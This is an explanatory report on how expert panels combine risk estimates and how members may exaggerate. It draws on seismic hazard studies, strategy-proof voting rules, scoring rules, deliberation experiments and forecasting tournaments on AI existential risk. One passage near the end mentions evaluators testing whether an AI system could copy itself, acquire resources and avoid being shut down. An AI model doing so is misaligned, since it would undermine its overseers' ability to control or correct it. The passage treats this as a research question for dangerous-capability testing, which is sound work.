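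In 1992 the Department of Energy issued a standard, *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves*, on which results to use for its own nuclear facilities. Livermore's results for the Savannah River site consisted of 2,750 curves, each giving the chance of shaking at different strengths under one set of assumptions. The standard reported that the highest curve alone supplied 13% of the mean, and the highest 21 supplied about half. The highest curve implied a 1 in 7.6 chance every year of shaking stronger than a quarter of the force of gravity, which the standard called extremely high given the region's history. Even averaged over 2,750 curves, that curve adds about 1 in 21,000 to the yearly probability.

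Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its own curves, much as the five-member panel's mean of 18.8% is above four of its five estimates. The two studies' medians were closer together than their means, and the Department of Energy settled on a factor of 1.2 to adjust the median at sites that only one study had covered. But Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites shown by the National Research Council panel.

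AI risk estimates can also span several factors of ten, so their means can have the same problem. Murray and colleagues weight their experts equally, so one expert's very high range could account for much of the average damage in their cyber risk models.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

According to the Department of Energy, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave input that could dominate the upper end of the results, particularly at sites built on rock. The standard calls him "LLNL-AE5" and attributes this finding to Livermore's own comparison of the two studies, *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States* (Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy, 1987).

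His model combined a Californian relationship between the strength of shaking and its visible effects with eastern data on how those effects fade with distance. Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, objected that eastern earthquakes differ in frequency, duration and type of wave, so the Californian relationship might not apply, and recommended leaving him out. No single model matched recordings of the 1988 earthquake at Saguenay, Quebec, at all distances, but his was generally inconsistent with them.

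A draft of the standard had included him, partly because his high figures were cautious and would keep engineering assessments stable until the dispute was over. A reviewer objected that including him raised the design figure for peak shaking by about 25 to 40% (*Part A Comments Continued*). An increase of that size can mean a large difference in probability. In Sobel's revised estimates for the Arkansas plant, for example, shaking that is a third stronger is about half as likely. The final standard excluded him from the calculation of its correction to the two studies.

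None of this shows that he was an advocate. The critics objected to his method and his fit to the data, and the standard contains no evidence that he wanted a high figure. He later changed his model, as an honest expert would after good criticism, though a person might also do it under pressure. He also wasn't responsible for everything at the top of the range. The highest Savannah River curves may also have come from the way Livermore converted one seismicity expert's scale into another. An honest expert with an unusual model can move a mean as far as someone who is exaggerating.

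The utilities' interest in low estimates doesn't settle the matter either. The Department of Energy found that the two studies had used some of the same experts, who had given broadly similar inputs, and that the studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty. It distrusted both studies' mean estimates, since some of EPRI's teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

In *Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1989), Savy of Livermore had recommended the median for design. The Department of Energy's working group compromised. It multiplied a median by 1.65 or 1.80, depending on the level of hazard, and used the result in place of the mean. This leaves some allowance for the upper tail without letting any one expert decide how large it is.

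### How far the gap closed

Livermore first traced the gap to technical choices: the smallest earthquake each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for soil conditions that only Livermore had made. The National Research Council panel observed that this didn't explain why competent scientists had chosen such different inputs. After further work, Livermore found that the cause was how the experts were questioned in the studies.

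Seismologists use the equation log N = a − bm to describe how often earthquakes occur, where N is the number of earthquakes and m is their magnitude. In the 1980s Livermore sent its experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. Few people can judge what a small change in b implies for a rare, large earthquake.

An invented example shows how the answers can go wrong. Suppose records show one earthquake of magnitude 4 every ten years. Values of a = 3 and b = 1 fit that record, as do 3.4 and 1.1, or 2.6 and 0.9. At magnitude 7, the three pairs give rates within a factor of four of one another. But a simulation that lets a and b vary even partly independently will sometimes combine a = 3.4 with b = 0.9. That pair gives about 13 times as many magnitude 7 earthquakes as the central pair, and six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the records show. Such a combination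 raises the mean even if no expert believes in it.

In 1992 Livermore interviewed the seismicity experts one at a time, showed them curves drawn from the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower. Livermore also questioned the ground-motion experts again after a workshop on recent research. Sobel reports that the new answers cut the mean estimates by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the force of gravity. The seismicity answers accounted for a factor of about 5, and the ground-motion answers for between no change and a factor of 10, depending on the site.

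According to the National Research Council panel, the difference between the studies fell from orders of magnitude to "small factors", though Sobel found that differences remained and were largest at sites on soil and sites with few earthquakes. A later abstract, *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP*, still mentions "substantial differences" from EPRI's results, but it isn't entirely clear whether it means Livermore's original figures or the revised ones.

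The smaller gap doesn't prove that the new figures were right. Before Livermore questioned the seismicity experts again, it told them what had been wrong with the first procedure, and critics had already publicly attacked the high means that procedure produced. Still, the experts could compare their answers with centuries of recorded earthquakes. People who estimate AI risk have no such record, so a committee that questions them again may get narrower ranges without being able to tell whether they are more accurate.

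### One in five or one in a hundred

After the dispute, the two government agencies and EPRI sponsored a committee to design a better procedure for expert panels. Its members describe a more extreme outlier in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998). In an earlier study, one expert had given a probability of one to future earthquakes of intensity XII throughout the northeastern United States. Intensity XII is the top of the scale and means total destruction.

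Suppose one expert on a panel of five says 100% and the other four say 1%. With equal weights, the mean is 20.8%. The geometric mean of odds is 100% if the expert has any weight above zero, because certainty means infinite odds. The person combining the estimates will want to reduce the expert's weight, but doing so seems to replace the panel's judgement with their own.

Budnitz and colleagues avoid this problem by aiming for a result that represents all informed scientists and treating the five panel members as a sample that may not be representative. The person in charge can ask the panel how many experts in the field hold the unusual view, and even the outlier may agree that they are the only one in a hundred. A weight of one in a hundred is then appropriate, even if the outlier is as credible as anyone else on the panel. This lowers the mean from 20.8% to about 2%. In the earlier panel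 of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80%, the same weighting would give about 4.3%.

This argument is attractive because people who disagree about earthquakes can still agree about how many of their colleagues share a view. It is less helpful when the lone expert knows something that the other ninety-nine don't. Budnitz and colleagues partly allow for this by defining an "outlier expert" as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. The second condition protects an unusual view with good evidence behind it only if the other experts judge that evidence fairly, and they may not do so on a committee whose members built rival models.

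Counting the informed community is also harder for AI risk than for earthquakes, because the community is small and closely connected. Employers can affect the count too. If 60 of the 100 people who know enough to have an opinion worked for AI developers, a weighting that represented the community would give the developers' staff 60% of the weight, regardless of who sat on the panel.

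## Can the counting rule remove the gain from exaggerating?

So far, only one of the five members has exaggerated, but the other four can too. Suppose the panel's honest estimates are still 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16%, and each member wants the group's figure to equal their own.

If the committee takes the mean, honest reports give 6%. The fifth member can raise that to 16% by reporting 66%. The others think that is much too high and cut their reports to zero, which lowers the mean to 13.2%. The fifth member then reports 80%, which brings the mean back to 16%. Now nobody has a reason to change, because the fifth member has the figure they want and the others can't report less than zero.

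The committee has ended up with the highest of the five estimates, and the reports of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 80% reveal very little about what its members think. The outcome also depends on the highest answer the form allows. If that were 20%, the same contest would end with reports of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 20%, and a group figure of 5%.

If the committee takes the median instead, honest reports give 4%, and no member can improve on that by exaggerating.

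### Moulin's theorem

A rule is "strategy-proof" if no member can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategy-proof when members have "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each member has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they lie above or below it.

Suppose the median is 4% and consider the member who wants 5%. Any report above 4% leaves the median unchanged, because the median depends on how many reports lie above it, not how far above they are. A report below 4% can only lower the median, moving it further from 5%. If this member reports 1%, the median drops to 3%. The same argument applies in reverse to the members who want less than 4%, and the member who wants exactly 4% already has it. The argument holds even if the other members report dishonestly.

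Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which members report only their favourite figure, and identified all those with three properties. Such a rule is strategy-proof, treats all members alike, and never picks a figure when another would suit some members better and none worse. In the modern statement given by *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026), a rule for n members has these properties if and only if it takes the median of the n reports together with n − 1 fixed values, which economists call "phantom" votes.

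A five-member committee therefore has four phantoms to place. Placing two at 0% and two at 100% gives the ordinary median. Placing all four at 100% gives the highest report, and placing all four at 0% gives the lowest. A regulator who wants a cautious figure could place one at 0% and three at 100%, which gives the second-highest report, 5% on this panel, and nobody could gain by exaggerating under that rule either.

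The mean isn't one of Moulin's rules, but when members exaggerate to pull it toward the figures they want, it gives the same result as one of them. The contest over the mean ends at 16%, which is the median of the five figures members want and four phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The committee is in effect using a median with phantoms, without having chosen their values.

Some strategy-proof rules also treat members differently. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the fixed values depend on which members want a low figure. For instance, a committee could let any majority lower the figure to 3%, but allow it to go below 3% only if the majority includes both outside members.

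### Where the guarantee stops

Moulin's theorem is about the figure a member wants the committee to adopt, which may differ from the figure they believe. Suppose a builder thinks the risk is 4% but wants the committee to act as if it were 16%, because they think regulators are too timid. Under the median they will report 16%, which is an honest report in the theorem's sense. The median removes their reason to report more than 16%, but the committee still can't learn from it that they believe the risk is 4%.

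A coalition that holds a majority controls the median, but its members can't all gain by misreporting. To push the median above 4%, at least one of the members who want 2%, 3% or 4% must report a higher figure, and that member will like the result less. The coalition therefore needs someone willing to accept a worse result on this question, perhaps because they share an employer with the others or expect a favour on the next one. Members have many opportunities for such trades because risk models have many parameters.

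They also create a difficulty even when no members form a coalition. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends results like Moulin's to several quantities at once, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that the value a member wants for one quantity doesn't depend on the values the group chooses for the others. A member who cares about a risk model's final result doesn't have separable preferences, because the model multiplies its parameters together. In this invented example, three members estimate the two steps of an attack.

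| Member | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A committee that takes the median estimate for each step and multiplies those medians gets 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If each member multiplies their own estimates first, the median of the results is 0.25. Both calculations are correct, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products.

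Member C thinks the result should be 0.25 and sees that the committee is likely to reach 0.15. By reporting 0.83 for step 2 instead of 0.5, C makes 0.83 the median for that step, and the product rises to 0.25. So the median does not prevent exaggeration here, even though it is strategy-proof for each step on its own.

The committee can avoid this by taking the median of the final results. But then it has no agreed value for either step. If a later experiment measured step 1, the committee couldn't put the new value into a common model and would have to go back to its members.

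### Rules that stop members scoring themselves

Another approach is to assume that builders will favour their own work and to prevent them from benefiting by doing so. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) studied how a group can divide a sum among its own members. Each participant reports only what the others deserve relative to one another, and that report has no effect on the participant's own share. If some division is consistent with everyone's reports, the group adopts it.

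A committee could divide 100% of the weight among risk models in this way. A builder would then have no reason to mark down a rival's model to gain weight for their own, the way players in the art exhibition experiment marked down their rivals' work.

De Clippel and his co-authors found methods that work for four or more participants and proved that none exists for three. An example suggests why three is too few. With three builders, each is the only one who can compare the other two, so no pair gets a second opinion. If C thinks A deserves twice as much as B, A thinks B deserves twice as much as C, and B thinks C deserves twice as much as A, no division fits all three opinions. The committee described earlier had one builder for each of three models, so it could not use the method.

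Choosing which models to admit is harder than dividing weight. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) examines how a group can vote to select some of its own members when each member cares only about being selected. For a rule to be strategy-proof in this setting, a member's vote must not affect their own chance of selection.

The difficulty arises with just two members and one place. If A and B vote for each other, a rule that doesn't use chance must pick one of them, say A. Now suppose B withdraws the vote for A. Only B has a vote, but a strategy-proof rule must still pick A, because otherwise B would gain by withdrawing the vote. Alon and his colleagues proved that, for any number of places that leaves out at least one member, every strategy-proof rule without chance will sometimes select a group with no votes when others have some.

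One solution is to split the members at random into two groups and fill about half the places from each group, using only the other group's votes. On average, the members selected have at least a quarter of the support that the best possible selection would have. With more places and more groups, the result gets close to the best possible. But with a single place, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible support.

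These are worst cases, but small committees would notice the loss in ordinary cases too. If six builders select two models this way, the two best models have a 40% chance of being in the same half, in which case the committee has to leave one out. The rule also ignores everything members know about the models in their own half. Protecting against coalitions lowers the guarantee further. Choosing two of ten members at random guarantees a fifth of the best possible support, and no coalition-proof rule can guarantee more than two-ninths.

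The theory of impartial selection also assumes that members care only about their own place. A builder whose model gives a low damage figure may want the committee to adopt a low figure, whoever produced it. A self-exclusion rule doesn't stop that builder from voting for another model with a low figure.

### Asking authors to rank their own work

Self-exclusion discards what builders know about their own models. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has tried to use that kind of knowledge in scientific peer review, where one author often submits several papers to the same conference. Under his "isotonic mechanism", authors rank their own papers before they see the reviewers' scores. The conference then adjusts the scores to agree with the ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

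If reviewers give four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third paper above the second, the scores 7 and 4 conflict with that ranking. The mechanism replaces both with their average, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

The adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores and can only bring them closer together. A false ranking tends to do this more than a true one. For example, an author with papers scored 8 and 4 keeps those scores by ranking them correctly but gets 6 and 6 by reversing them. Su (2022) proved in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if their benefit from a score is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Such authors would rather have one outstanding paper and one poor one than two average ones.

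Su also proved that a ranking is the most detailed information his approach can reliably get from such authors. If a conference asked them for exact scores, they would inflate the scores. His approach can get nothing from an author with only one paper.

The convexity assumption fails when authors want as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with one paper worth 2 and two worth −1 each, where a conference accepts anything that scores at least zero. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. Ranking the best paper last makes the mechanism average all three scores to zero, so all three are accepted. A committee that admits every risk model above a quality threshold would create the same incentive to rank dishonestly.

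It is less clear how often the temptation would matter. In simulations with two papers, *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) found that honest ranking was usually still in the interest of authors who cared only about acceptance, except when one paper was much better than the other. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, found that past conference data fitted the convexity assumption for best-paper awards but not for acceptance. They also proved that if each author may nominate only one paper, honesty is an author's best strategy as long as they prefer higher scores to lower ones.

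The main trials took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, 1,342 authors ranked their own papers, covering 2,592 submissions. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment cut the mean squared error by 19 to 23%, depending on how they combined rankings from co-authors.

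*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) found that the papers authors ranked highest later received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and that these rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. However, authors may promote their favourite papers more, which would also increase citations.

These results are weak evidence about strategic behaviour, because the authors knew that their rankings would not affect any decision. Only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. ICML ran further trials in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it used the rankings in its decisions for the first time. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference flags papers whose scores change a lot under the mechanism, and the area chairs who oversee the reviews can then look at them again.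 The chairs see how large the change is but not its direction, so they can't tell whether the authors think better or worse of the paper than the reviewers do.

For papers with several authors, the conference averages the scores from each author's ranking. This method reduced error the most in 2023, but it doesn't generally guarantee that authors do best by ranking honestly. Two slightly less accurate methods do, under certain conditions. The organisers therefore gave up some theoretical protection against dishonest rankings in exchange for accuracy that was measured when nobody had a reason to cheat. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rejoinder* that a randomised experiment is under way at the 2026 conference and that they expect to report on it later in the year. No results appear to have come out by early October.

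The mechanism's inventor has helped run and analyse its trials, and is now one of the officials running the 2026 experiment. The same arrangement raised doubts about violence-prediction tools. No outside team has yet repeated the work on the mechanism.

Few committees on AI risk could use the mechanism as it stands, since a builder with only one model has nothing to rank. A team with several models could rank them. Murray and colleagues, for instance, built nine models of cyberattacks, and a committee could ask them which they trust most. The committee would also need independent scores for each model.

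### Paying for accuracy

A committee can also try to change what members want by rewarding accurate estimates. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable penalty in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A forecaster who reports the probability p receives a penalty of (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. A score with this property is called a "proper scoring rule".

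Honest reporting is no longer the best strategy if the forecaster has something else at stake. Imagine a committee that fines members $1,000 times their Brier penalty, and a member who believes the risk is 4% but gains $1 from outside for every percentage point they report. That member does best by reporting 9%. If the outside gain is $10 a point, the best report is 54%. The exaggeration is proportional to the outside gain divided by the fine, so the committee would need fines comparable to what members or their employers stand to gain, which may be hundreds of millions of dollars for a company deciding whether to release an AI system.

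The Brier score also does little to discourage exaggeration about rare events. Under the same $1,000 fine, a member who believes a probability is 50% and reports 60% can expect to lose an extra $10. A member who believes it is 0.1% and reports 1%, a tenfold exaggeration, can expect to lose only about eight cents extra.

For the catastrophes that matter most, the committee may never be able to calculate the fine. Nobody will collect it after a large enough disaster. If a high estimate leads a company to add safeguards and no attack follows, the committee will fine the member whose warning may have prevented the attack. Scoring is more practical for the steps that researchers can observe, such as the results of uplift studies, but an advocate can estimate those accurately and still exaggerate the rest.

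### Scoring opinions without outcomes

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. They get a higher score if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and a separate score for the accuracy of their prediction.

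People should treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and the method relies on this. Suppose a large group of experts is asked whether an AI system would substantially help a criminal group. Those who privately think "yes" expect 50% of the group to say "yes", while those who think "no" expect 33%. If 60% then say "yes" and 40% say "no", the geometric mean of the predictions is about 43% for "yes" and 56% for "no". An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "yes" scores about +0.34 and "no" about −0.34.

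An expert who thinks "yes" can't know in advance that 60% will agree, but she knows that people who think "no" will probably underestimate how many share her view. She therefore expects the share of "yes" answers to be higher than the average prediction. Someone who thinks "no" expects the same of "no". Prelec proved that in a large enough group, if everyone else is honest, each person maximises their expected score by being honest too.

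The proof assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. AI risk experts don't obviously fit that description. Field's survey found two camps with different basic views of what AI is, and someone from one camp might not regard their own opinion as evidence of what the other camp thinks. The group must also be large, because on a committee of five, one answer changes the actual share by 20 percentage points. Later researchers designed versions for small groups, but these need other assumptions.

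Honesty isn't the only stable outcome either. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they all score as well as they would by telling the truth. People are unlikely to do this by accident, but a group of colleagues could agree to do something similar. An outside stake distorts answers here for the same reason as under the Brier score.

Even if the truth serum works perfectly, it shows only what experts think. If they all rely on the same misleading benchmark, it will reward them for honestly reporting the resulting mistake. It would still help a committee tell exaggeration from belief, but not choose between two sincere builders.

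### Requiring everyone to agree

Some committees try to guard against error by acting only when all members agree. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that this can increase the error it is meant to prevent. Their argument was about juries, but it also applies to a committee that must be unanimous to clear an AI system for release.

Suppose six members each run a private test that is right 70% of the time, on a system that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. All six want the correct decision, and none is an advocate. If each voted with their own test result, they would clear a dangerous system less than 0.1% of the time.

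But a member whose test indicates danger should still vote to clear the system if the other five are following their tests. Her vote makes a difference only if all five vote to clear it, since otherwise it stays blocked. In that case, five tests indicate safety and only hers indicates danger, so the odds are about 30 to 1 that the system is safe. The others can reason the same way, and if they all ignored their tests, the votes would contain no information.

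The stable outcome is in between. Members whose tests indicate danger vote to clear the system about 65% of the time, and the committee wrongly clears about 19% of dangerous systems. If four votes out of six were enough to clear a system and everyone followed their own test, the committee would wrongly clear only 7%. Unanimity also blocks more safe systems, about 49% instead of 26%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that as the group grows, the chance of such errors approaches zero under a majority rule but not under unanimity.

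This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that members know which figure they want. If a committee needs everyone's consent to raise its figure, it ends up with the lowest report, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that taking the lowest report is strategy-proof under that assumption, just like taking the median. But the six members here would change their minds if they could see one another's tests, so each has a reason to base their vote on what the others' votes would reveal, and no choice of phantoms removes that reason.

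Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six players voted on which of two jars the experimenters were using, after each player had privately drawn a ball that matched the jar 70% of the time. Under unanimity, many voted against their own evidence, as predicted. In groups of three, players whose ball pointed to "innocent" voted to convict about 36% of the time, close to the predicted 31%. In groups of six, they did so about 48% of the time, below the predicted 65%.

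The group decisions didn't fit the theory as well. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, where the theory predicted more. Enough players voted unpredictably that somebody usually blocked a conviction. Suppose a six-member committee must agree unanimously to clear a system, and members vote to clear 48% of the time despite a danger result. They would wrongly clear about 7% of dangerous systems, roughly the same as under majority rule, but they would also block about 64% of safe ones.

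The players all earned more when their group was right, so the experiment tests unanimity among people who share a goal. Under unanimity, a builder with a stake in the outcome would also have a veto. In some sessions, the players took a straw poll before the binding vote, and most used it to reveal what they had drawn.

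## Does open discussion correct advocacy or strengthen it?

A committee judging AI risk models usually talks before it votes, but unlike the players in the jury experiment, some of its members may want a particular result. Discussion can correct their advocacy if it brings out evidence the others lack. Experiments show that discussion often fails to bring out such evidence, even when nobody has a stake in the answer.

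### Evidence that only one member holds

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985). Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each, while all three had four bad points. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of those groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones, along with a more flattering account of a rival. The four members still had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

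Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has a one in four chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all five know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 25% chance. Stasser and Titus also cite a "norm of advocacy", a social expectation that members will argue for the option they already prefer. In the groups with divided information, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, but no more of his faults. All seven of those groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

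Later studies have supported this result. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that groups choosing between two professors spent more time discussing what all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

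Everyone on an AI risk committee has probably read the same benchmark results, but one member may be the only person who knows that banks have changed their defences, and a model's builder may be the only one who knows that her experts misread a question. Unlike the students, the builder has a reason to hide what she knows. But a committee that meets for months can demand written reports and question people about them, which the students could not do.

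### Groups that already lean one way

Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already favoured. When Stasser and Titus gave students all the information, support for A, the better choice, rose from 67% before the discussion to 85% after it. When they divided the information so that most students preferred B, the worse choice, support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

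Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested this with political opinions in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They formed ten groups of about six people, half of them in liberal Boulder and half in conservative Colorado Springs, and asked them to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder participants' private answers were more liberal after the discussion than before it, and the Colorado Springs participants' answers were more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank.

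Discussion can rightly make a group's views more extreme. Suppose five members start out thinking an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each then sees separate evidence that is twice as likely if the system is dangerous. Each should put the probability of danger at 67%. Once they share their evidence, the odds of danger are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, and all five should say 97%. But if they all read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence and should stay at 67%. A chair can therefore learn more by asking members what their opinions are based on than by noting how firmly they agree after discussion.

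An advocate on a like-minded committee may not need to exaggerate, because discussion will push members somewhat further in the direction they already lean. The choice of members therefore affects the result through discussion as well as through their votes or weights. A committee drawn mainly from AI developers could end up with a lower risk estimate than its members brought to the first meeting, and one drawn mainly from campaigning organisations could end up with a higher one.

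### Seeing the other estimates

Members can influence one another without exchanging any arguments. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in twelve groups of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many assaults Switzerland had recorded in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question.

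When students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates shrank sharply, but the group's collective error hardly changed. They also became more confident.

A group's estimates can converge without their average becoming more accurate. Suppose the true probability of an attack is 12%, and three committee members estimate 4%, 6% and 14%. After seeing one another's figures, they revise their estimates to 7%, 8% and 9%. The mean is 8% both times, so the committee's error is unchanged. The members' average squared error has halved, from about 35 to 17, which may be why they feel they have learned something. But their range no longer includes the true value. Reporting "between 7% and 9%" would therefore mislead readers more than reporting the original disagreement.

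Lorenz and colleagues did find a slight fall in collective error, mostly when students saw the average. This was partly luck, because they measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which was too low on all six questions, while a few huge guesses made the ordinary average too high. Moving towards the average therefore helped. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the experiment's results with a mathematical model and concludes that whether social influence helps or harms depends on how accurate and how varied the initial estimates are.

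*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes an online experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone in a network had the same number of contacts, seeing their contacts' answers made the group's average more accurate. People with good first estimates tended to revise them less, so the others moved towards those estimates. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right.

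On a committee of builders, a member who won't change their estimate may be the best informed or an advocate. The panel used earlier had estimates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16%. Suppose members see the mean after each round, and four move halfway towards it while the fifth stays at 16%.

| | Lowest four estimates | Fifth member | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 4, 5% | 16% | 6% | 4% |
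| After one round | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| After two rounds | 5.5, 5.75, 6, 6.25% | 16% | 7.9% | 6% |

If this continued, everyone would end up at 16%. Using the median limited the fifth member's influence when people reported privately, but it can't do that once members adjust their estimates toward the mean. After two rounds the median is above the 5% threshold that would trigger a safeguard in the earlier example. If the chair showed members the median instead of the mean, and they moved halfway toward it, the median would stay at 4%. The fifth member would then have to persuade the others with reasons, which a committee should want whether that member is right or wrong.

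### A tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people discussed AI risk at length. The first was a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were specialists in AI or other threats to humanity, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

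Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI experts or superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

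Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with one another enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

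### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call every two weeks in which a member of each side had to summarise the other's views.

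The participants were estimating the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, so even the small convergence was partly a response to events outside the discussion.

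The organisers selected people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had already heard months of argument in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. A more typical group of experts might change their estimates more.

Participants and organisers collected about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

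That effect is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who now says 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more, because 10% of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic can therefore be completely open to evidence and still expect to move very little, while a concerned participant who says 25% has more room to move.

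The two sides agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it by 2450.

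They also disagreed about which outcome needed a long chain of events. Sceptics tended to argue that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to argue that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each chain has five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The chance of extinction is about 3% under the first argument and about 97% under the second. Two people could agree on the probability of every step and still reach opposite conclusions, so arguing over any one step would not resolve their disagreement, which is about the structure of the risk model.

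### Entrenchment or different worldviews

One explanation for the lack of convergence is that people were defending positions they already held. Karger and colleagues lean towards this view of the 2022 tournament. They say the result would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions whose outcomes were unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

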